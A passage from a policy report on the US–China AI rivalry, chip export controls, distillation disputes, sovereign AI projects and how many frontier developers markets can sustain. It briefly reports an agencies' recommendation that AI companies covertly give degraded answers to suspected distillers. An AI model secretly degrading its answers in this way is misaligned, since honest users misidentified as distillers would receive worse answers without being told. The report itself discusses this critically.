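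American companies also block Chinese customers. OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. In early 2025 the US Navy and NASA told their staff not to use DeepSeek, and Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state government devices. Private American companies can still use Chinese open-weight models, and some do, but congressional investigators have pressured them to stop.

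American and Chinese developers are also coming to rely on different chips. Most AI software for Nvidia's chips uses a system called CUDA, and BCG says companies would have to rewrite most of that software to run it on Ascend chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Developers can still move open-weight models between the two kinds of chips, but BCG expects this to become more expensive as developers in each country optimise their models for that country's chips.

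If the United States and China close their markets to each other, the total number of developers can rise while each customer has fewer to choose from. In the entry model described earlier, a market of size S = 100 supports four developers if each spends F = 4 on its model. If governments divide that market in half, each half supports √(50/4) − 1 developers, or two after rounding down. The world still has four developers, but each customer can choose between only two. A market four times as large supports nine developers if it is open. If it is divided, each half supports six, for a total of twelve. Customers in countries that buy from both sides could choose among all twelve.

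### How the chip controls work

Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The United States can restrict their sale to China because its export rules cover chips made with American technology, wherever the factory is. The rules score a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly how many trillion operations it can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2023, can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The main limit has been 4,800 since October 2023.

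| Date | American policy | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sellers need a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines | Nvidia designs the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips |
| October 2023 | The new performance limit covers the H800 | Nvidia designs the H20, which scores about 2,400 |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system | The Trump administration never enforces it |
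| January 2026 | Officials start to consider sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, case by case | Ten Chinese companies get approval |
| November 2026 | Many foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies need a licence | Existing suppliers have 90 days to get one |

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022. American officials have sometimes worked to get chips into China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency that enforces the controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

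China then limited the imports itself. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, says that a number of China's big internet firms had recently received roughly 10,000 H200s apiece, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. On 17 November, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation products to China, without explaining why.

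A Chinese company can train a model on chips that never enter China by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began to require a licence if a data centre supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 760 H100s would take more than four years to reach California's threshold for a frontier model. A company below the limit could therefore adapt a model or serve a modest number of customers, but could not train a competitive frontier model.

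The threshold applies to linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one customer's work among several buildings. But the rule exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts, and officials will have to distinguish this work from AI training on similar chips. The rule also requires licences for sales to five countries where the United States thinks smugglers are likely to divert chips, and makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

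### How Chinese developers coped

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had access to as much computing power as about 2.8 million H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This includes domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips, and is about 14% of the world total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. The two estimates use different methods, but together they suggest that China got at least half its computing power by renting or smuggling chips.

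The shortage gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to do more with each chip. One common method is to divide a model into many parts and use only a few of them for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 uses only about 3% of its parameters at a time, which greatly reduces the arithmetic needed for each answer. Researchers at Google helped develop the technique, so it gives Chinese companies no lasting advantage. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says that scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations in Chinese open-weight models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) says that Chinese developers also compete on measures other than raw ability, partly because of these constraints and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

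Chinese chips have replaced American ones only to a small extent. Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. China now requires state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run efficiently on Ascend chips, but still did at least part of the training on Nvidia chips.

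Huawei's main near-term difficulty is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that feed data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With only Chinese memory, it might produce about 1% as much until 2028. The memory shortage should ease by 2030, but Huawei can't use the most advanced manufacturing processes, and Epoch AI expects its chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) attributes much of this gap to the export controls. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

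Smuggling has supplied more compute than some Western developers own. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about as much compute as xAI had then. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because successful smuggling leaves few records. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with the controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren also wanted to know "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

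### Fewer Chinese developers, or later models?

Four years after the first export controls, BCG named seven Chinese companies that develop leading models, including start-ups and large technology firms. At least one start-up, 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped pretraining its largest models around the beginning of 2025, and Lee gave cost as the reason. Scarce chips may have added to the cost, but Inflection and Adept also gave up in the United States, where export controls did not restrict them, so 01.AI's withdrawal is weak evidence that the controls reduced the number of developers.

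There is better evidence of delay. By one measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in early December. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. Neither figure shows how far behind the Chinese companies would have been without controls.

A rough calculation shows that compute can't explain the gap by itself. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer with 1/k of the leader's compute reaches that level about

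8 × log₂ k months

after the leader. BCG cites an estimate that the United States has eight times as much AI compute as China. With k = 8, Chinese developers would be 24 months behind. A lag of three months corresponds to k = 1.3, and one of nine months to k = 2.2.

Part of the discrepancy comes from comparing whole countries. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers and split the rest among several developers and many experiments, so their largest training runs may not be eight times as large as China's. Chinese models may also be further behind in customers' use than on benchmarks. Finally, followers can learn from what the leader publishes or from its models' answers, and the latter practice is the source of the dispute over distillation.

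US export controls on chips seem so far to have delayed Chinese developers more than they have forced them out. But if a model must be within two months of the best one to count as a frontier model, a three-month delay excludes every Chinese developer. The controls could also force out more developers over time, because a start-up that survives a shortage when a leading model needs 10,000 chips may give up when one needs 500,000.

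### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (now Z.AI) have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

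American developers block users in China, so the companies allegedly sent many requests through proxy services known as "transfer stations", bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. The agencies say that Moonshot used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that distillation is the core of all six companies' development. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of getting this data.

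Some dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek conflict. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month before Anthropic released Claude 3.7, the first model on the list. Two other listed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 later in 2025, so the agencies may mean those updates. The listed models released after January can't have been used to train the original R1, which convinced many people that China had nearly caught up.

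American officials raised the issue at a meeting in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were willing to act if it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitments, according to an American official cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters story. Distillation is legal, and American companies use it too. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, but breaking those terms is not necessarily theft.

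The same American official said that the U.S. government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports that analysts see other explanations. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the agencies' public evidence does not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

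A small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, even though a few billion tokens would be a tiny part of the trillions used in pretraining. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and described a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that started with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train a model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to a company short of chips because it can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times.

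Distillation can't replace a company's own pretraining, and a developer still needs enough compute to train on the answers it collects. Distillation probably explains a substantial part of why Chinese models acquire a new skill so quickly after an American model shows it, but less of why they cost so little to run. Cutting off the supply of answers and measuring how much the gap grew would test this. The agencies have urged American developers to detect distillation and share information about it. But the United States is also restricting access to rented chips, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which policy was responsible.

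The agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, much as Anthropic's withdrawn policy allowed. A company that mistook an honest user for a distiller would then give that user worse answers without telling them.

Distillation helps more Chinese developers stay close to the frontier, but their models may share more mistakes with American ones. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too much could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. If the United States stopped distillation completely, China might have fewer competitive developers, but their models would be more independent of American ones.

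### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

A company that is short of chips can attract more users than it can serve, as Moonshot did in July. When it publishes its model's weights, customers and cloud companies can run the model on their own chips. The developer gives up some income but gains users it could not have served itself. Foreign customers who would not send confidential documents to a Chinese company can also keep those documents on their own machines.

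Publishing weights speeds up the work of other Chinese developers too. BCG says they build directly on each other's weights and designs, which has helped several companies stay competitive. Publishing weights also suits Beijing's "AI+" policy, because a factory can adapt a free model without waiting for the developer to build a suitable product. The policy aims for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

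Chinese models also attract developers with their low prices. In May 2026 China's top model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, cost $1.71 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for GPT-5.5, the top American model. In late 2025 total downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones. These downloads show that developers in other countries want an alternative, though not that they use the models regularly.

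Rivalry has given users outside both countries models that they might not otherwise have had. Neither Washington nor Beijing can stop them from using Chinese weights they have already downloaded, which helps anyone worried about being cut off, although models adapted from the same weights can share the same hidden defects. The supply of new models also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. A company that reached the frontier might decide to charge for its best model instead, as the American leaders do, and Beijing might decide that the weights are too valuable to give away.

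### The number of developers in the United States

The United States government is a valuable customer but doesn't finance most of the industry. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For comparison, $200 million is little more than 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The contracts matter more as a sign that the Pentagon wants several suppliers, a preference that its quarrel with Anthropic has probably strengthened.

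Private investors provide far more. BCG calculates that American start-ups have raised around $380 billion in AI-related venture capital since 2023. China's largest technology companies spent $63 billion on capital investment in 2025, and their American counterparts spent more than six times as much. The American government helps by regulating lightly and encouraging exports of American chips, models and software as a package. Fear of losing to China makes both politically easier. But several developers could leave the market together, because the companies have announced more than $1.5 trillion of deals with each other since 2024. BCG warns that a failure at one could quickly spread to the rest.

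National security concerns can also reduce the number of developers. Schmidt noted in 2022 that the United States wanted strong technology companies to compete abroad while critics wanted to break them up at home. A government that fears China may be reluctant to weaken its largest companies, even if they make it harder for new ones to enter. In 2024, a congressional commission studying competition with China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program", and a severe crisis over Taiwan would give that proposal more support.

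Security rules would have a smaller effect. If the government required every frontier developer to protect its weights from foreign spies, each would have to pay for guards, secure buildings and background checks, however few customers it had. In the entry model with S = 100, raising the fixed cost from 4 to 7 would reduce the number of developers from four to two. If the government instead paid half of each developer's original cost of 4, the market could support six. An order like the one in June 2026 is also more dangerous for a company that depends on one model than for Google, which also has advertising revenue.

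### The number of developers in China

China spends less than the United States but spreads the money among many companies. Cities and provinces invest in technology firms alongside national funds because they want jobs and a successful local company. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu. Such investors may keep a developer in business after private ones would have given up. China also has a very large domestic market where American competitors are largely absent. BCG projected that China would account for more than half of the tokens processed worldwide in the second quarter of 2026.

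Serving all those users takes chips away from training. China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be enough for only about four developers the size xAI was at the end of 2025, even if nobody else in the country used any. The low end of ChinaTalk's range would be enough for two, and the high end for seven. China can have more developers if they train smaller models, but as frontier models require more computing power, fewer of those developers will have enough chips to train one.

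The Chinese government can relieve its shortage of AI chips by importing more, or it can concentrate the existing ones in fewer companies. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would raise China's supply by about a fifth, which could support another large developer or several smaller ones. Keeping them out creates demand for Huawei's chips and makes Chinese AI less vulnerable to American sanctions and to any disruption at TSMC, but it leaves Chinese developers with less compute in the meantime. Beijing has not announced a plan to merge developers, but it could reduce their number without one, because officials already decide which companies may import the best chips.

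## Can countries other than the United States and China sustain a frontier developer?

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to secure AI that foreign companies or governments cannot withdraw or control. The most capable model in the world has been American at every point since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and most of the closest followers are Chinese, so other countries depend on foreign developers for the best models. A single country outside these two could probably sustain a frontier developer only with a large subsidy every year. A group of countries could afford the subsidy more easily but would have to agree on who controls the developer.

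### What foreign customers lost in June 2026

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with no warning to customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and applied even to the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic shut both models down within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Its older models stayed available.

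The government and Anthropic disagreed about a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Foreign customers lost access even though they had no part in the dispute.

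Their legal position is not reassuring. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department relied on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It is unclear whether the rules cover such access, because using software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export.

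The department lifted the restrictions after 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). It can reimpose them when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Since then, foreign governments have had to wait for some of the strongest models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). It already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Having two suppliers helped the agency, but the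 same government can restrict both. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers because of that government's concerns.

It is unclear who now decides which customers get a new model. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites two people who said in July that the White House had taken over this decision from the developers. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. A June executive order invites developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before its release and lets the government choose "trusted partners" to share the early access, according to *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (WilmerHale, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the administration reportedly finished the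 detailed framework in August but declined to publish it. A foreign government therefore can't easily find out how to qualify for access.

Companies can also cut off customers on their own initiative, as Anthropic did with Chinese-owned firms. Governments worry about higher prices too, but competition has so far pushed prices down.

In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) argues that these fears are overblown. Reiners describes the June order as a hasty reaction to a security scare, and argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than shutting off the services of the country's most profitable companies. The argument is persuasive about deliberate coercion, but Europe lost access in June even though nobody was trying to coerce it, and the lack of intent would not have helped a hospital that relied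 on Fable. Reiners also reports that the EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to ask for guaranteed access to American chips and models and did not get it.

### What governments are building

Governments use the word "sovereign" for projects with different aims. Gordon (2026) observes in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that Europeans mostly want to keep personal data at home, that the Middle East and much of Asia want a local industry, and that smaller economies fear a foreign supplier will cut them off. A data centre on national soil can keep data at home even if it runs only foreign models, but it does not secure access to the next version of those models.

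A model for a national language can be cheap to train. Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, trained one in Cantonese for around $250,000. Its founder says that governments, the most likely customers for sovereign AI, don't need the most powerful models. Such a model may suit a school or a police station, but it can't replace Mythos for finding flaws in software. A model sold under a national brand may also be built abroad. In September 2026 Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, introduced an Arabic model that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built.

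The table gives examples from seven places, taken from government and company announcements between 2024 and 2026. Only some of these projects aim for the frontier.

| Place | Developer or programme | Money announced | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and the EU | Mistral | About €30 billion for seven large data centres | 24,000 AI chips in Jupiter, a German supercomputer |
| Britain | Cosine's Lumen Sovereign | £400 million for computing | About 5,400 chips in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol |
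| South Korea | A state competition that began with five teams | Chips and data for the teams | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips on order, mostly for companies |
| Japan | Several companies, including Preferred Networks | Subsidies for computing since 2024 | Time on rented machines |
| India | Sarvam AI | About $1.2 billion for a national AI programme | About 4,100 chips lent to Sarvam |
| The Gulf | Humain in Saudi Arabia, the Falcon models in the United Arab Emirates | Money from state funds and institutes | Up to 35,000 advanced chips for each country's main AI company, under American licences |
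| Canada | Cohere | Up to C$240 million | Space in a Canadian data centre |

One estimate of how far eight developers were behind the frontier included only one from outside the United States and China, Mistral, and put it almost 18 months behind in February 2026. This gap grows by a month for every month without a new release, so a later release may since have narrowed it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts five notable models from South Korea in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China, but a model can be notable without being near the frontier.

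Britain's project is at an early stage. Cosine, a start-up about three years old, announced Lumen Sovereign four days before the American order. It had signed memorandums with BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large companies to help design the model (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). Such memorandums show interest but don't commit the companies to buy anything. Cosine plans to train the model on Isambard-AI. If all 5,400 chips were used only for this, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would take about seven months to reach 10²⁶ operations, a total that Grok-3's training had probably passed by February 2025.

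The EU's plans are much larger. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues expected it to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* reported in November 2026 that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had spoken of seven, costing about €30 billion, and had said that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. Five gigafactories would have at least 500,000 chips. xAI alone had the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025, although newer chips are each more powerful than an H100. Any capacity the gigafactories used to run American models for European customers would not be available for training.

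Europe and its partners start with much less computing power than the United States or China. Abecassis and colleagues add up the known computing clusters as of October 2025 and find the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. Their source omits a large share of the world's AI chips, so the proportions are more informative than the totals.

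### What a subsidy has to cover

The entry model from the market section shows roughly how much a government would have to pay. With a market of S = 100 and a fixed cost of 4, four developers survive. A fifth would earn 100/6² = 2.78, so its government would have to supply the other 1.22, or about 31% of the fixed cost.

The newcomer also takes business from the other four developers, which earn 2.78 each and lose 1.22. If one of those four leaves the market, the remaining four developers, including the newcomer, each earn 4 and break even. The newcomer then no longer needs a subsidy, but its government has only replaced a foreign developer, so there are still four. Their governments would have to pay 6.1 in total to keep all five in business.

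This assumes that customers like the new model as much as the others. Suppose instead that it is some months behind, and customers will pay d less for each unit. If a − c = 10 and b = 1, which gives S = 100, the newcomer sells (10 − 5d)/6 units and earns a margin of (10 − 5d)/6 on each, so its profit before fixed costs is ((10 − 5d)/6)².

| How much less customers will pay per unit (d) | What the newcomer earns | Subsidy needed, as a share of its fixed cost |
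|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.78 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 83% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% |

A small disadvantage is expensive because the newcomer sells less and also earns less on each sale. Anthropic was spending about $13 billion a year on research computing in the first half of 2026. A government would pay about $4 billion a year to cover 31% of such a budget, or almost $11 billion to cover 83%. The £400 million that Britain pledged for computing would last less than two months even if it covered only the 31% share.

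Lower prices would offset only a little of the subsidy. A fifth developer raises the total gain to customers worldwide from 32 to 34.7, so a country with a tenth of those customers would gain 0.27 in return for a subsidy of 1.22. The remaining 0.95 is what the country pays for insurance against a cut-off. Whether that is worth paying depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much harm it would do.

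### One developer for many countries

Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, propose that countries share the cost of a joint developer that would compete with the American and Chinese ones. The proposal is meant for what they call bridge powers, countries with good researchers, data and some computing power, but not enough resources to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country becomes dependent if it adopts foreign AI, but its economy and army fall behind if it doesn't. Under MacAskill's proposal for an international project, by contrast, members would stop training frontier models anywhere else.

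Sharing the costs of a frontier developer makes economic sense because ten countries can use the same model and pay to train it only once. If the developer needed $13 billion a year for research computing, each of ten equal partners would pay $1.3 billion.

The partnership would have a few main sites, fewer than one per member, because researchers and chips are more productive together. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and would receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. Governments would supervise the managers but leave daily decisions to them. The partnership would bet on new research ideas and on reliability rather than try to outspend American companies. Banks and hospitals need reliability, and according to the proposal, the market undersupplies it.

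CERN, which European countries founded in 1954, is the precedent for sharing costs, since its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. Airbus is a closer match in other ways, because it had to win customers from an established American leader. European governments supported it with repayable loans, and in 2003 it delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time, almost three decades after its first airliner entered service. But a leading AI model may be out of date within months, while an airliner can sell for decades. Abecassis and colleagues accept that a partnership would have to move much faster than these precedents.

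Delay would be costly. The blueprint projects that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the largest computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These projections assume that the costs keep growing at their past rates of 2.4 and 1.9 times a year, respectively, and the blueprint includes a warning that the projections are unreliable. If they are roughly right, a partnership that spent three years negotiating its treaty would face a training run about 14 times as expensive as when it began.

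The partnership would also need chips from American companies, as the paper acknowledges in a note, so the US government could hold it back by restricting chips alone. The members would have some leverage in return if they included the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes machines essential for producing advanced chips. The EU has already used a little of that leverage. According to Reiners, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, only after France had informal guarantees that members need not copy American export controls on equipment such as ASML's.

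The blueprint calculates that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left those countries long ago for well-paid jobs in California, so it measures the size of the talent pool but not how many would return. Citation counts also reflect academic work more than the practical skill of running a huge training job. The blueprint notes that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite its money and chips, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

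Shared control may be the hardest problem. Every government would like a main site on its own territory, but the plan works only if most of them don't get one. Spreading the training across many sites would be fairer, but Project Tapestry's tests suggest that the model would be worse unless the sites merged their work often. The blueprint leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish the weights. Those choices determine whether partners could cut off a member, for example if the country with the largest data centre elected a government that no longer wanted to share. The blueprint argues that several members with different interests would find it harder to agree on withholding a model than one government would, but a host country might act without their agreement.

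A partnership that never reached the frontier would still leave its members with trained engineers, good data and data centres. These would make failure less of a loss, but they would not provide the guaranteed access to frontier AI promised in the blueprint.

### Managing dependence instead

Samira Gazzane argues in the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) that countries should not try to build every layer of AI themselves. More than 60 have published national AI strategies, but only a handful have paid for computing power to support them. Gazzane recommends that governments decide for each layer, from energy and chips to data, models and applications, whether to build at home or rely on a trusted partner. A country with cheap energy and few researchers should choose differently from one with strong universities and no data centres.

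Luca Belli, a legal scholar in Brazil, reaches a similar view in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment. Belli calls self-sufficiency a "logistical impossibility for most countries", defines AI sovereignty as the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and divides it into eight layers that include education, energy and cybersecurity as well as models. By this definition, a country can gain sovereignty without owning a frontier developer, for instance by training enough experts to test foreign models and enough engineers to switch between them.

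This advice is affordable to follow, and most countries have no better option. But it depends on partners being trustworthy, and Gazzane doesn't explain how to judge whether they are. Britain and Germany would have seemed well placed in early June 2026, but both lost access to Fable along with everyone else. Omran Sharaf, an official from the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere said governments were concluding that they would work with American suppliers where possible and "build around what we can't". That approach is close to Gazzane's advice but places less trust in partners.

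A country can also concede too much for access. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) argues against Europe accepting almost any terms for American models, including special treatment for big cloud companies on energy and building permits. Data centres built on such terms could deepen the dependence they were supposed to reduce. A government bargains better if it has something the supplier needs or has a replacement ready.

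Gazzane's approach and the blueprint overlap. A country that joined a multinational developer would still rely on partners for most layers, but would own a share of the model layer. The main disagreement is about how long a cut-off might last and how well a country could cope with the alternatives.

### Open-weight models as insurance

A foreign order cannot recall an open-weight model that a government has already downloaded. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. At the rate of progress that METR measured, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little under half as long as the best model can. Many ministries could manage with such a model during an 18-day interruption.

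Several countries already build on such models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Singapore's national programme uses Alibaba's Qwen and predicts that American restrictions will push more countries to do the same. Reiners thinks that Europeans, too, may find Chinese models irresistible because they are cheap and nobody can switch them off, even as Europe has become warier of Chinese technology.

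A stored model is much weaker insurance against a long cut-off, because it stays the same while frontier models improve. If task lengths keep growing at METR's rate, and a country's model starts four months behind and isn't replaced for a year, the best model will by then handle tasks about 22 times as long. The country could still do everything its model allowed at the start, but a rival economy or a hacker with the newest model could do far more.

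New open-weight models may also come more slowly. American limits on rented computing power and new barriers to distillation are delaying Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose the release of weights once open models become dangerous enough. They also point out that some licences restrict use. Meta's Llama licence, for example, rules out most military uses. An army could still run a downloaded copy, but it may not want to rely on violating the licence.

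A stored model is no use without chips to run it, so a government that rents all its computing power from American cloud companies could keep the weights and still be unable to use them. Buying chips in a hurry could also be difficult. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the American rule of November 2026 brings closer scrutiny to chip sales for data centres abroad. A serious safeguard therefore includes enough domestic computing power for essential services, along with staff who have practised with the model and tests for hidden defects and political bias. This costs much more than downloading the model for free, but far less than sustaining a frontier developer.

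How much a country should spend beyond this fallback depends on the losses the fallback wouldn't prevent. Suppose that losing the best foreign models for a year would cost a country $30 billion with no replacement, and $10 billion with a well-prepared open-weight model. Without the fallback, paying $1.3 billion a year for a share in a multinational developer would be worthwhile if the chance of such a cut-off were above about 4% a year. With the fallback, the chance would have to be above 13%. The damage figures are invented, and they leave out the industry and influence that a successful developer would bring. But the fallback is useful whether or not a joint developer succeeds, and a country can have it ready years sooner.

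## How many frontier developers are there, and how many should we expect by 2030?

Three developers, all American, met the strictest common standard for a frontier developer in late 2026, and 47 met the loosest. Anyone forecasting the number for 2030 therefore has to choose a standard first.

### Four ways to count

| Criterion | Developers | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Best model within three months of the top score on Epoch AI's capability index (October 2026) | 3 | United States |
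| A model on the OECD's frontier of quality for price (April 2026) | 8, up from 2 three years earlier | United States and China |
| A publicly known model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train (mid-2025) | 12 | 7 American, 3 Chinese, 1 French, 1 Saudi |
| A language model for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding (April 2026) | 47, up from 9 in January 2024 | Most of the leading models are American or Chinese |

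The first row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, three points is about two and a half months of progress.

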